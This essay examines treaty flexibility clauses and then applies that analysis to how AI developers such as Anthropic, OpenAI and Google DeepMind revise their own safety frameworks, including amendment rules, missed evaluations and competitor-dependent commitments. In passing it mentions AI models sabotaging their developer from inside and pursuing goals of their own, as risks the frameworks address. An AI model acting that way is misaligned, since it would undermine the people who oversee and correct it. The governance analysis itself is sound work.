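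The Paris Agreement scores 1, which makes it slightly more flexible than the average environmental agreement. Most people who have followed climate policy would call it far more flexible, because each country decides how much to cut. IISD's *The Paradox of Pledging* (2021) notes that there are few rules on what a national pledge must contain and no international oversight of its content. None of the index's six items covers this, because the index measures ways out of an obligation, and a government that can write its own obligation has less need of them.

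### What equal weights assume

An index of this kind gives every item the same weight, so a kind of clause counts for more when more items cover it. Three of the six items (notice, minimum validity and partial withdrawal) concern withdrawal, which can therefore supply half of the maximum score. Reservations can supply a sixth. The index does not cover amendment procedures.

To use a reservation, a state has to know, when it joins, which part of the treaty will trouble it. It can withdraw after something has gone wrong, but it usually has to give up the whole treaty. A government that fears one particular inspection rule will therefore want the right to make reservations, while one that doesn't know what to fear will want a short notice period for withdrawal.

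Whether the items need to rise and fall together depends on what the score is for. If they are all meant to measure one underlying quality, they should move together, and if they don't, at least some of them are measuring something else. If the score is a basket, like a price index, they don't need to move together, but anyone using the score has to defend the weights. A price index, for example, would not give rent and bread equal weight.

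The published range gives a rough test of the thermometer view: none of the 2,090 agreements has four or more of the six items. The mean of 0.878 items per agreement implies that the average item appears in 14.6% of agreements. If each item appeared in exactly that share, independently of the others, about 11 agreements would have four or more. The number would be nearer five if some items were much more common than others. It would be higher than 11 if, as the thermometer view implies, flexible treaties tended to have every item and rigid ones none. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) quotes Koremenos and Nau's similar conclusion that flexibility provisions "are not simply chosen as a set; nor do particular pairs go together".

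Scoring silence as zero is another source of error. An agreement gets the reservations point only if it explicitly allows reservations. The 71% of agreements in Mitchell and colleagues' data that don't mention reservations would therefore score the same as agreements that ban them, even though the default rule allows reservations.

Scores can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. Peacock and colleagues, the same three researchers, examined which of 619 environmental agreements states signed, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because these protect each member from sudden departures by the others. Few agreements have such long periods. The index counts a long notice period as rigidity. If some of the other items attract signatures by offering insurance, the effects could cancel out in the total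 score, and a researcher who used that score to explain membership could find no effect.

One alternative to adding up the clauses is to classify each text by its combination of clauses. Bélanger and Morin's *Treaty amendment procedures* sorts procedures into types this way, so a rule with a veto at one stage and a majority at another isn't placed in the middle of a scale. However, types are harder to use in a regression than a single number, and six yes-or-no items already allow 64 combinations.

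### When one clause does the work of another

A state that can leave a treaty easily has less need of an escape clause. Suppose a state would lose 10 a year by keeping its promise through a two-year crisis, and 4 by leaving and later rejoining. If it cannot leave, it loses 20. If it can leave with a year's notice, it loses 10 during the notice period and 4 from leaving and rejoining, or 14 in total. With three months' notice, it loses 6.5. An escape clause that removed the whole loss would therefore be worth 20, 14 or 6.5 to the state, depending on how quickly it can withdraw.

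This works only if the state can rejoin without losing much. If leaving and rejoining meant a loss of 30, the state would stay and endure the crisis, and the escape clause would be worth 20 whatever the notice period. Exit is therefore a decent substitute for escape in the Paris Agreement, which a country can rejoin in thirty days, but a poor one in an organisation whose members could refuse to readmit a state or ask for new concessions first.

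COIL offers a hint of substitution. Koremenos reports that only 13 of its 234 agreements, about 6%, have no escape clause, no withdrawal clause and no limited duration. We can compare this with what chance would produce. Escape clauses are missing from 81% of the sample and withdrawal clauses from 30%. If 40% of the agreements also have no end date, and the three features are unrelated, the expected number without any of them is

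$$0.81 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 234 \approx 23.$$

There are only about half that many, as we would expect if negotiators who leave out one of these clauses tend to include another.

The subject of a treaty could produce the same result without negotiators trading one clause for another. Human rights agreements nearly always have withdrawal clauses but have little use for end dates, since nobody expects the duty not to torture to end. A loan agreement has an end date because the loan does, and neither side may have thought about withdrawal. A sample that mixes the two kinds will therefore contain few agreements with neither clause. A better test would compare treaties on the same subject, but even there the evidence is mixed, since investment treaties with strict rules also tend to be difficult to leave.

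### Do deeper agreements have more ways out?

Trade agreements have the best data on how flexibility relates to depth. A deeper agreement commits its parties to more, for example by liberalising services as well as goods and by protecting foreign investors and intellectual property. *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2014) uses the DESTA coding of 587 preferential trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. Deeper agreements had more measures that let a government temporarily withdraw its concessions, and the relationship held with controls for other factors.

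They add, however, that the relationship is weaker for democracies than for other regimes, and that governments that make a deep agreement more flexible also attach more conditions to using that flexibility. The second point fits Rosendorff and Milner's argument that countries must bear a penalty for using an escape clause.

It also makes the simple count misleading. A shallow agreement might have one safeguard that a government can use whenever it likes, while a deep agreement has three that each require an investigation and expire after two years. The deep agreement has the higher count, but a government in trouble might get relief more easily under the shallow one. The finding supports the claim that deep agreements have more flexibility clauses, but not that they are looser, and the conditions suggest that governments worked to prevent that.

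I would also worry about length. An agreement that covers only tariffs needs one safeguard, while an agreement with chapters on goods, services and investment may have an exception in each. If every chapter adds one commitment and one exception, depth and flexibility will be perfectly correlated even though nobody traded one for the other. Counting exceptions per chapter would help rule this out.

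The correlation between depth and flexibility also doesn't show which came first. Governments may promise more because they have a way out, or they may agree to an ambitious deal and then look for a way out of it. Uncertainty about the future can also lead to deeper agreements, since companies that face unpredictable policy abroad value firm rules on investment and competition. In that case, flexibility would accompany the depth.

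### Insurance against a powerful partner

Morin and colleagues built their index to test an explanation based on power. Many environmental agreements set up a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all the members that makes further decisions. When a weak state signs, it doesn't know what the conference will decide in ten years, and a powerful state can't credibly promise not to use its power there. Flexibility clauses let the weak state limit the damage if the powerful state does. The argument resembles that of Daßler and colleagues on the founding treaties of organisations, but it covers several kinds of clause as well as exit.

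The prediction concerns a combination. A conference among equals is not much of a threat, and neither is a powerful partner in an agreement that leaves nothing to decide later. In its simplest form, the test fits an equation such as

$$F = a + bC + cP + d\,CP,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the agreement has such a body and $P$ measures how unequal the parties are. The argument requires $d$ to be positive, meaning that a conference raises flexibility more when power is more unequal. About 41% of the agreements (865) either create a collective body or give new functions to an existing one, so there are plenty of cases on each side. Morin and colleagues find that the results support their hypothesis.

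A combined prediction is less likely to hold by chance than a simple one. Scientific uncertainty could readily explain why agreements with a conference are more flexible, since a conference and flexible terms both help parties deal with unknowns. It is less obvious why that uncertainty would be greatest where the parties are also most unequal.

Testing the six items separately could be more informative than testing their sum. A short notice period or a right to withdraw in part would help a state that dislikes a later decision of the conference, but a right to make reservations at ratification would not, because the state would have to use it years before the decision exists. If the insurance argument is right, the combination of unequal power and a conference should raise scores on the withdrawal items and leave the reservations score roughly unchanged. If scores on all the items rise together,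 the cause is probably something else, such as longer and more carefully drafted texts.

### Copied clauses and earlier agreements

Negotiators may also copy a clause from the last treaty without much thought about the problem at hand. Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig make this argument about trade agreements, many of which repeat large parts of an earlier agreement word for word. Final clauses are likely to be copied because they are technical and standard, and a delegation that has spent long sessions on tariff cuts is unlikely to reopen the notice period.

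Peacock and colleagues found something similar in decisions to sign. The more environmental agreements a state had already signed with a given type of withdrawal clause, the more likely it was to sign another with the same type. They suggest that approving a familiar clause may let officials confirm that they were right the last time, or that people may come to like what they have seen often. They expect this effect mostly where little is at stake, as in a choice between 12 and 24 months' notice. One counterexample is the *pari passu* ("in equal step") clause in international financial contracts, which governments routinely accept although hardly anyone knows what it means and it exposes them to costly lawsuits.

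A lasting preference, as well as familiarity, could also explain the pattern. A state that consistently prefers short notice would have signed such agreements in the past and would sign them now, whether or not past exposure influenced it. Similarly, a government may rationally copy any kind of clause because it suited the earlier agreement and suits the new one too.

But copying weakens the statistics. If 500 agreements automatically copy their withdrawal clauses from 50 templates, the data contain 50 design decisions rather than 500, and the true margin of error is about three times what a calculation that treats all 500 as independent gives ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$). A researcher can check for copying by comparing the clauses' wording, which a code sheet of ones and zeros doesn't preserve.

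Copelovitch and Putnam argue that parties with earlier agreements trust each other more and so include fewer safeguards in new ones, whereas copying would make a new agreement resemble the last. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare the first and fifth agreements between the same governments on the same subject, provided nothing else important had changed in the meantime.

### The trouble with finding uncertainty

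Rational Design relies on uncertainty more than any other explanation, and it is awkwardly easy to confirm. The political scientist John Duffield objected that almost every subject involves some uncertainty, so a researcher who looks for it will find it. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010) repeats the point and adds that nearly every institution also has some flexibility, because nobody can write a complete contract for a continuing problem.

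If 95% of agreements face some uncertainty, and 94% have an escape clause, a withdrawal clause or a limited duration (the COIL figure), then about 90% will have both uncertainty and flexibility even if the two are unrelated. A case study that finds uncertainty at the start and a flexible treaty at the end is therefore weak evidence that one led to the other. COIL's later coding of uncertainty as high or low partly addresses this problem, because it separates agreements by how much uncertainty they face.

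Thompson also objects that such studies leave out how states choose the terms. Rational Design holds that states pick flexible terms because they are uncertain, so the negotiations should show governments treating uncertainty as an obstacle to a deal, considering flexibility as a remedy and then bargaining over its form. If delegates never mention uncertainty and argue only about who will pay, the theory is in doubt even if the treaty matches its predictions.

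He also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. General uncertainty affects everyone, as when nobody knows how fast the climate will warm. It calls for transformative flexibility, meaning terms that the parties can revise. Particular uncertainty affects some states more than others, as when one country can't predict what cuts will do to its industry. It calls for adaptive flexibility, meaning relief for that country alone. An index that adds end dates and exceptions together combines the two kinds of flexibility, so it can't be used to test the two predictions separately.

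A third kind, which Thompson calls means flexibility, shares features with both. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrial countries but let each country choose how to meet its target, including by trading allowances with the others. A country whose own cuts proved expensive could buy allowances from another without any change to the treaty.

Thompson followed the climate negotiations through two stages, which holds constant much that would differ between a climate treaty and, say, a fisheries treaty. Uncertainty is a good explanation for the flexibility of the Kyoto Protocol as governments agreed it in 1997. It does not explain the later changes, which made the regime more flexible still. Although uncertainty persisted, he attributes those changes to governments pursuing their own advantage and to bargaining power.

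The protocol's rules help explain how bargaining power could grow. It needed ratification by industrial countries that together produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, rejected it in 2001. After that, the remaining countries could not reach the threshold without Russia's 17%, so any large emitter that hesitated was in a strong position to ask for easier terms. Someone who coded only the final rules would have recorded an uncertain subject and a flexible regime, and counted this as support for the theory.

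### Telling the explanations apart

Treaty clauses are not assigned at random, so every comparison here is between governments that chose different terms for their own reasons, though some comparisons are better than others.

| Explanation | A useful comparison | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The same parties and subject, before and after an unexpected shock | New agreements are looser after the shock |
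| Insurance for weak states | Unequal parties, with and without a conference | More exit rights where there is a conference, at the weaker side's request |
| Pressure from strong states | Negotiating positions of strong and weak states | The strong ask for flexibility and get it |
| Copying | Agreements from one template on different problems | The clauses match anyway |
| Earlier ties | First and later agreements between the same parties | Fewer safeguards as the parties get to know each other |

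Researchers can use existing data to test for copying quite well, because the texts are public. They can also test whether unequal power matters more when there is a conference. The data are much less useful for distinguishing between the two explanations of how power affects flexibility. In Morin and colleagues' account, weak states obtain flexibility as protection from strong ones, while in Thompson's account of the later climate talks, it went to governments with the leverage to demand it. In either case, the data would show that unequal parties have flexible treaties.

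To separate them, a researcher needs to know who asked for the clause and who resisted it. Researchers can learn this about the climate regime from records and interviews, but they have no such evidence for most of the agreements in COIL's random sample, so Thompson's method works best on the least typical treaties.

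## How developers' frameworks provide for their own change

A treaty's text seldom shows which government asked for a flexible clause, but an AI developer's safety framework has only one author, the developer, which is also the only party it binds. The developer decides which dangers the framework covers, which test results trigger stronger safeguards and what those safeguards are, and it can revise all three. Frameworks differ in who inside the company must approve a change, what the company must publish about it, and whether a rival's conduct can alter the company's own requirements.

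Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It keeps past versions of the policy online with a changelog, so the revisions are fairly easy to follow.

### Who may change Anthropic's policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes. The Board of Directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, with no minimum notice, so outsiders may first learn of a change that day. It must also record the differences in the changelog.

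The trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy than over the policy itself.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Changing the policy | The Board, after consulting the trust |
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the Board and the trust |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks other developers already pose | The Board and the trust must also approve |
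| Choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |
| Interpreting an unclear provision | The Responsible Scaling Officer |

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing the dangers its models pose. The trust can block a report that argues, in effect, that rivals are just as dangerous, but it can stop an amendment that removes the need for its approval only through whatever influence it has on the directors.

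The policy has no separate procedure for waiving a requirement, but some of its requirements are loose enough that Anthropic can depart from them without a waiver. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy departures from it, generally in a later Risk Report. The company also sets goals for its safety work in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the roadmap, it undertakes to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because the company can't achieve it.

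One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined, and the goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October. The old wording remains in a public archive, so readers can check whether the company met a goal or diluted it.

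Anthropic's policy includes several checks on compliance. About once a year, the company must commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though the reviewer does not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the Board receives quarterly updates on these reports. If a breach is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the Board and may tell the public.

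### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | In effect from | Days since the last version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | New capability thresholds, less prescriptive testing, longer interval between evaluations |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New weapons threshold; threshold for automating AI research split in two |
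| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Two groups of insiders excluded from a security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Threshold for automated research clarified; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
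| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Threshold for automated research revised again; rules on Risk Reports changed |

Five of the eight revisions took effect within 134 days in 2026. By comparison, environmental treaties with an amendment procedure averaged 1.42 amendments in Bélanger and Morin's data, often over several decades.

The revisions tightened some provisions and loosened others, which their number alone doesn't show. Version 3.2 gave the trust new powers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each time it redacts part of a public Risk Report, but it also reduced the number of employees entitled to the fully unredacted text, from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200 people. Anthropic explained the reduction by citing the sensitivity of some of the material and the company's growth.

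Small revisions are easier to trace than large ones. Anthropic (2026) provides redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 on the web page where it logs updates to the policy, but not for 2.0 or 3.0. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is a single sentence describing it as a comprehensive rewrite, with a link to a blog post. A reader who wants to know exactly what the rewrite removed has to compare it with the previous version.

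Anthropic also lists the latest policy changes in its Risk Reports. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on five changes since the previous report, including the two revised thresholds.

### Three days late

When Anthropic released version 2.0 in October 2024, it disclosed that it had not fully kept to version 1.0. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and said the extra days had let its staff draw out the models' abilities more fully. Version 2.0 doubled the interval to six months.

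There were three other shortfalls. Anthropic had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some evaluations didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to show the safety margin in version 1.0, which required a model to remain safe even after a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency). Version 2.0 dropped that margin as a fixed requirement because, Anthropic argued, nobody could yet measure it with confidence.

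The longer interval is out of proportion to the breach. A two-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay, but the revision added about ninety days to every later interval. Anthropic's reason was broader, as it had found that the three-month schedule forced staff to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. That reason would have been just as sensible if the evaluations had finished on time. But Anthropic presented the change as a way to resolve the missed deadline, and concluded from its review, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility.

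Disclosing the breach counts in the company's favour. Outsiders could not have found a three-day delay in an internal test schedule, and the company could have hidden the breach by changing the interval without mentioning the delay.

### Eight days before activation

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It includes a security standard meant to stop attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

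Eight days earlier, version 2.2 had narrowed the security standard. The previous text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The revised footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, including those acting for themselves. Anthropic described this as a minor revision.

It argued that the danger from weapons-related models comes from many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they make little difference to that risk. The threat it associated with automated AI research is a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't usually depend on theft.

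This argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it when it wrote the standard, because nothing in it depended on events in May 2025. The timing suggests that the company examined the footnote closely only when it would soon have to comply with it. The security staff may have noticed that the requirement served no purpose, or they may have been unable to meet it in time. An outsider could not tell which without knowing whether Anthropic's security on 22 May would have satisfied the old wording. The dates do show that the standard Anthropic activated was weaker than the one it had published two months before.

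### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this to the policy's first version, which committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

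Those earlier versions allowed limited exceptions. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second series of versions let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the United States government to regulate.

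Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made competitors, previously covered in a footnote, central to the policy. It separates Anthropic's plans, which apply whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ considerably in some places. For models that could replace scarce expert knowledge in designing new biological weapons, the industry recommendation probably means security at the fourth of five levels on a scale devised by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on specific threats.

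Appendix A lists three situations in which Anthropic commits to do more, depending on its competitors. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
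| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

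Neither commitment to delay applies if a careless competitor is level with Anthropic. They also don't apply when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because both require clear or strong evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the three situations has arisen. Outside those situations, it commits only to "strongly consider" a pause where that would make its models safer. Version 3.1 states explicitly that the company may always pause if it thinks it should, though this was already allowed.

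Anthropic justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The effect of a pause on total risk depends on how strongly rivals react. Suppose Anthropic's models add 2 units of risk and everyone else's add 6. If Anthropic pauses and the others' risk rises to 7, the total falls from 8 to 7. But if the others gain Anthropic's customers and staff and their risk rises to 9, the pause has increased the total. The policy includes no estimate of this reaction, and Anthropic notes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

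Anthropic has since delayed work without being obliged to. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. The article also reported that, after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research on future models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay had not followed any safety incident.

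*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announces these measures and describes them as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic writes them into the policy, the amendment rule does not cover them, so the company could shorten the 14 days without the Board's approval or a changelog entry.

### Redefining the trigger

A developer can also change its obligations by redefining the event that triggers them. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, one way to reach the threshold is for the rate of AI progress to double for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automating research. The new rate must be at least twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed significantly.

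The second comparison can determine whether the threshold is met. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year. They would now improve by only 5 because the easy gains are gone, but AI tools keep the rate at 10. The tools have doubled the rate from what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met, because doubling the old rate would take 20 points a year. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, not a case where AI offsets a slowdown, and conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

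The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the relevant section with access to a private version of the report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

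Because the result is so close to two, a small change in the definition could decide whether the policy's further provisions apply. One of these provisions requires Anthropic to obtain a full external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and contains redactions that matter to judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable, although the trust can also request a review. METR's review took place as part of a wider assessment in which Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from what METR published, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

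On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's policy page. Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have revised the definition a third time, which is evidence against the suspicion that it moves every threshold as it approaches. The declaration did not lead to an automatic pause, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Its plan for this threshold is to conduct security research, log its own AI development comprehensively, test its models' behaviour and safeguards, and report publicly on all of these.

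### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework. In the version of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. That version has a clause for the case in which another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on four conditions. It must

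- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm; and
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The minimum safeguards under the fourth condition depend on the rival's, so if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with very few. The main constraint is then the third condition, which OpenAI assesses itself. That condition also becomes easier to satisfy as the world gets more dangerous, because one more poorly protected system adds less to the total risk. If five developers each relied on such a clause in turn, every step could look small while the combined effect was large.

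OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's Appendix A treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival lacks them, so the stricter rule applies when it is unsure. Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, so without that evidence it can continue. But OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards when a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic's plans for its own safeguards stay in place. Both companies can rewrite these provisions at any time, so any comparison holds only for the versions compared.

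The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, states that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, in that one developer's safeguards have much less value to society if the others have none. The reservation is more general than OpenAI's clause, which concerns a specific release by a specific rival. It could apply to the entire framework and doesn't require any particular event to have occurred.

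### The case for and against easy revision

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and some of its early rules show why a developer would want a policy it can revise. Version 1.0 specified how much computing power the company should spend on drawing out a model's abilities during testing. Such details go out of date quickly when testing methods change every few months. If the Board had to approve each new test, evaluators might keep using a poor one because it was already approved. Anthropic later found its lists of required safeguards "overly rigid" too.

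Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, made a related argument in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He favoured commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will have these protections", and wanted developers to adopt rough ones early and improve them with experience. He argued that nobody yet knew enough to write good ones, and that waiting until somebody did could take too long. A company that expected to be held to its first draft forever would have good reason to make it vague. Treaty negotiators face the same difficulty, which is why many prefer a short first term.

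The argument is most persuasive for the technical parts of a framework. It is less so for the promise to stop, which is meant to bind the company when stopping would hurt it. A developer that can drop the promise then has done little more than predict its own behaviour. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate and critic of Anthropic, makes this complaint about version 3. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces Calvin's list of grievances, one of which is that the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying a model.

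Both lists are accurate. Amodei's shows that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue for safety, but Calvin is asking what would make it do so again under a different chief executive or with more pressure from investors. Amodei writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Outsiders can't check that promise because it depends on what the company believes.

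Critics can also point to the timing of the changes. The longer test interval followed a missed deadline, and the narrower security standard came eight days before the standard applied. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the whole structure. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a product of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

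Three cases of this kind are suggestive, but companies learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it, so honest revisions would tend to cluster around the same dates. The content of each change is better evidence. We would expect a company that had merely discovered a flaw to replace the faulty requirement with a better one of similar strength. Anthropic partly did this in February 2026. It had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and version 3 of its framework made broader Risk Reports compulsory. But version 3 did not replace the unilateral promise to stop with anything of similar strength.

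GovAI notes that many procedural commitments, such as having a Responsible Scaling Officer, survived from the first version through the second series. They remain in version 3.4. Over three years, then, Anthropic has kept or strengthened most of its promises to assess, report and consult, but has loosened those that could halt its work. The promises to report are easier to keep, and they also let outsiders see that the others have been loosened.

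A middle course would be to make some parts of a framework harder to change than others. A framework could let technical staff update the tests, require the Board's approval for new thresholds, and give an outside body a veto over changes to the conditions for pausing. It could also require thirty or sixty days' public notice before a weaker rule took effect. Anthropic's trust already has a veto over the choice of reviewers, so the company would not need a new institution to hold the outside veto. However, a veto could also block a revision that made the policy safer but looked weaker on paper.

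### What the law requires when a framework changes

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the commitments, their approaches may evolve, but they should explain changes and the reasons for them in public updates. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies set those thresholds themselves, so they can comply by raising them. Even so, this promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that makes delay conditional on what competitors do.

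GovAI observes that companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Developers had written the frameworks voluntarily, and legislators attached duties to them.

| Instrument | Regular review | Duty when the framework changes | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | No fixed interval | Explain the change publicly, with reasons | None |
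| California, SB 53 (in force from January 2026) | At least once a year | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Once a year | Publish the revised text after a material change | Civil penalties |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | Record how and why it changed, with a version number and date, and send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Voluntary to sign, but signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act |

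None of these forbids a developer from weakening its framework or requires it to get approval first. California gives developers thirty days after a change to publish their justification, so a developer may use the new rule before the public can read the reasons for it. If SB 53 had applied in May 2025 and had covered the narrowing of ASL-3 as a material change, Anthropic could have published its reasons as late as 13 June, three weeks after it activated the standard.

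SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. A developer that finished an evaluation three days late could therefore be in violation, but it could lawfully lengthen the interval beforehand if it explained the change. This gives developers a reason to amend early and to promise less in the first place. Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade agreements similarly implies that a government will accept a strict promise more readily if it can lawfully suspend it, whereas a developer would lawfully escape a promise by rewriting it.

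A company can also keep its legal compliance framework separate from its own safety policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy states that the company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework the weaker of the two documents and complains that it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company makes one submission for the law and another "for real". If only the compliance framework counts as the framework under SB 53, the duty to justify material changes applies only to that document, and Anthropic could revise the Responsible Scaling Policy under its own rules alone. California's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk would still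 apply to what Anthropic publishes about either document.

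## Which treaty categories fit a text its author can rewrite

A state usually can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, because the Vienna Convention presumes that the parties meant to stay. But a company policy has no other parties, so the company can ordinarily change it through whatever internal process it likes, even if the policy has no amendment clause. A statute or a contract with a customer may still restrict the company.

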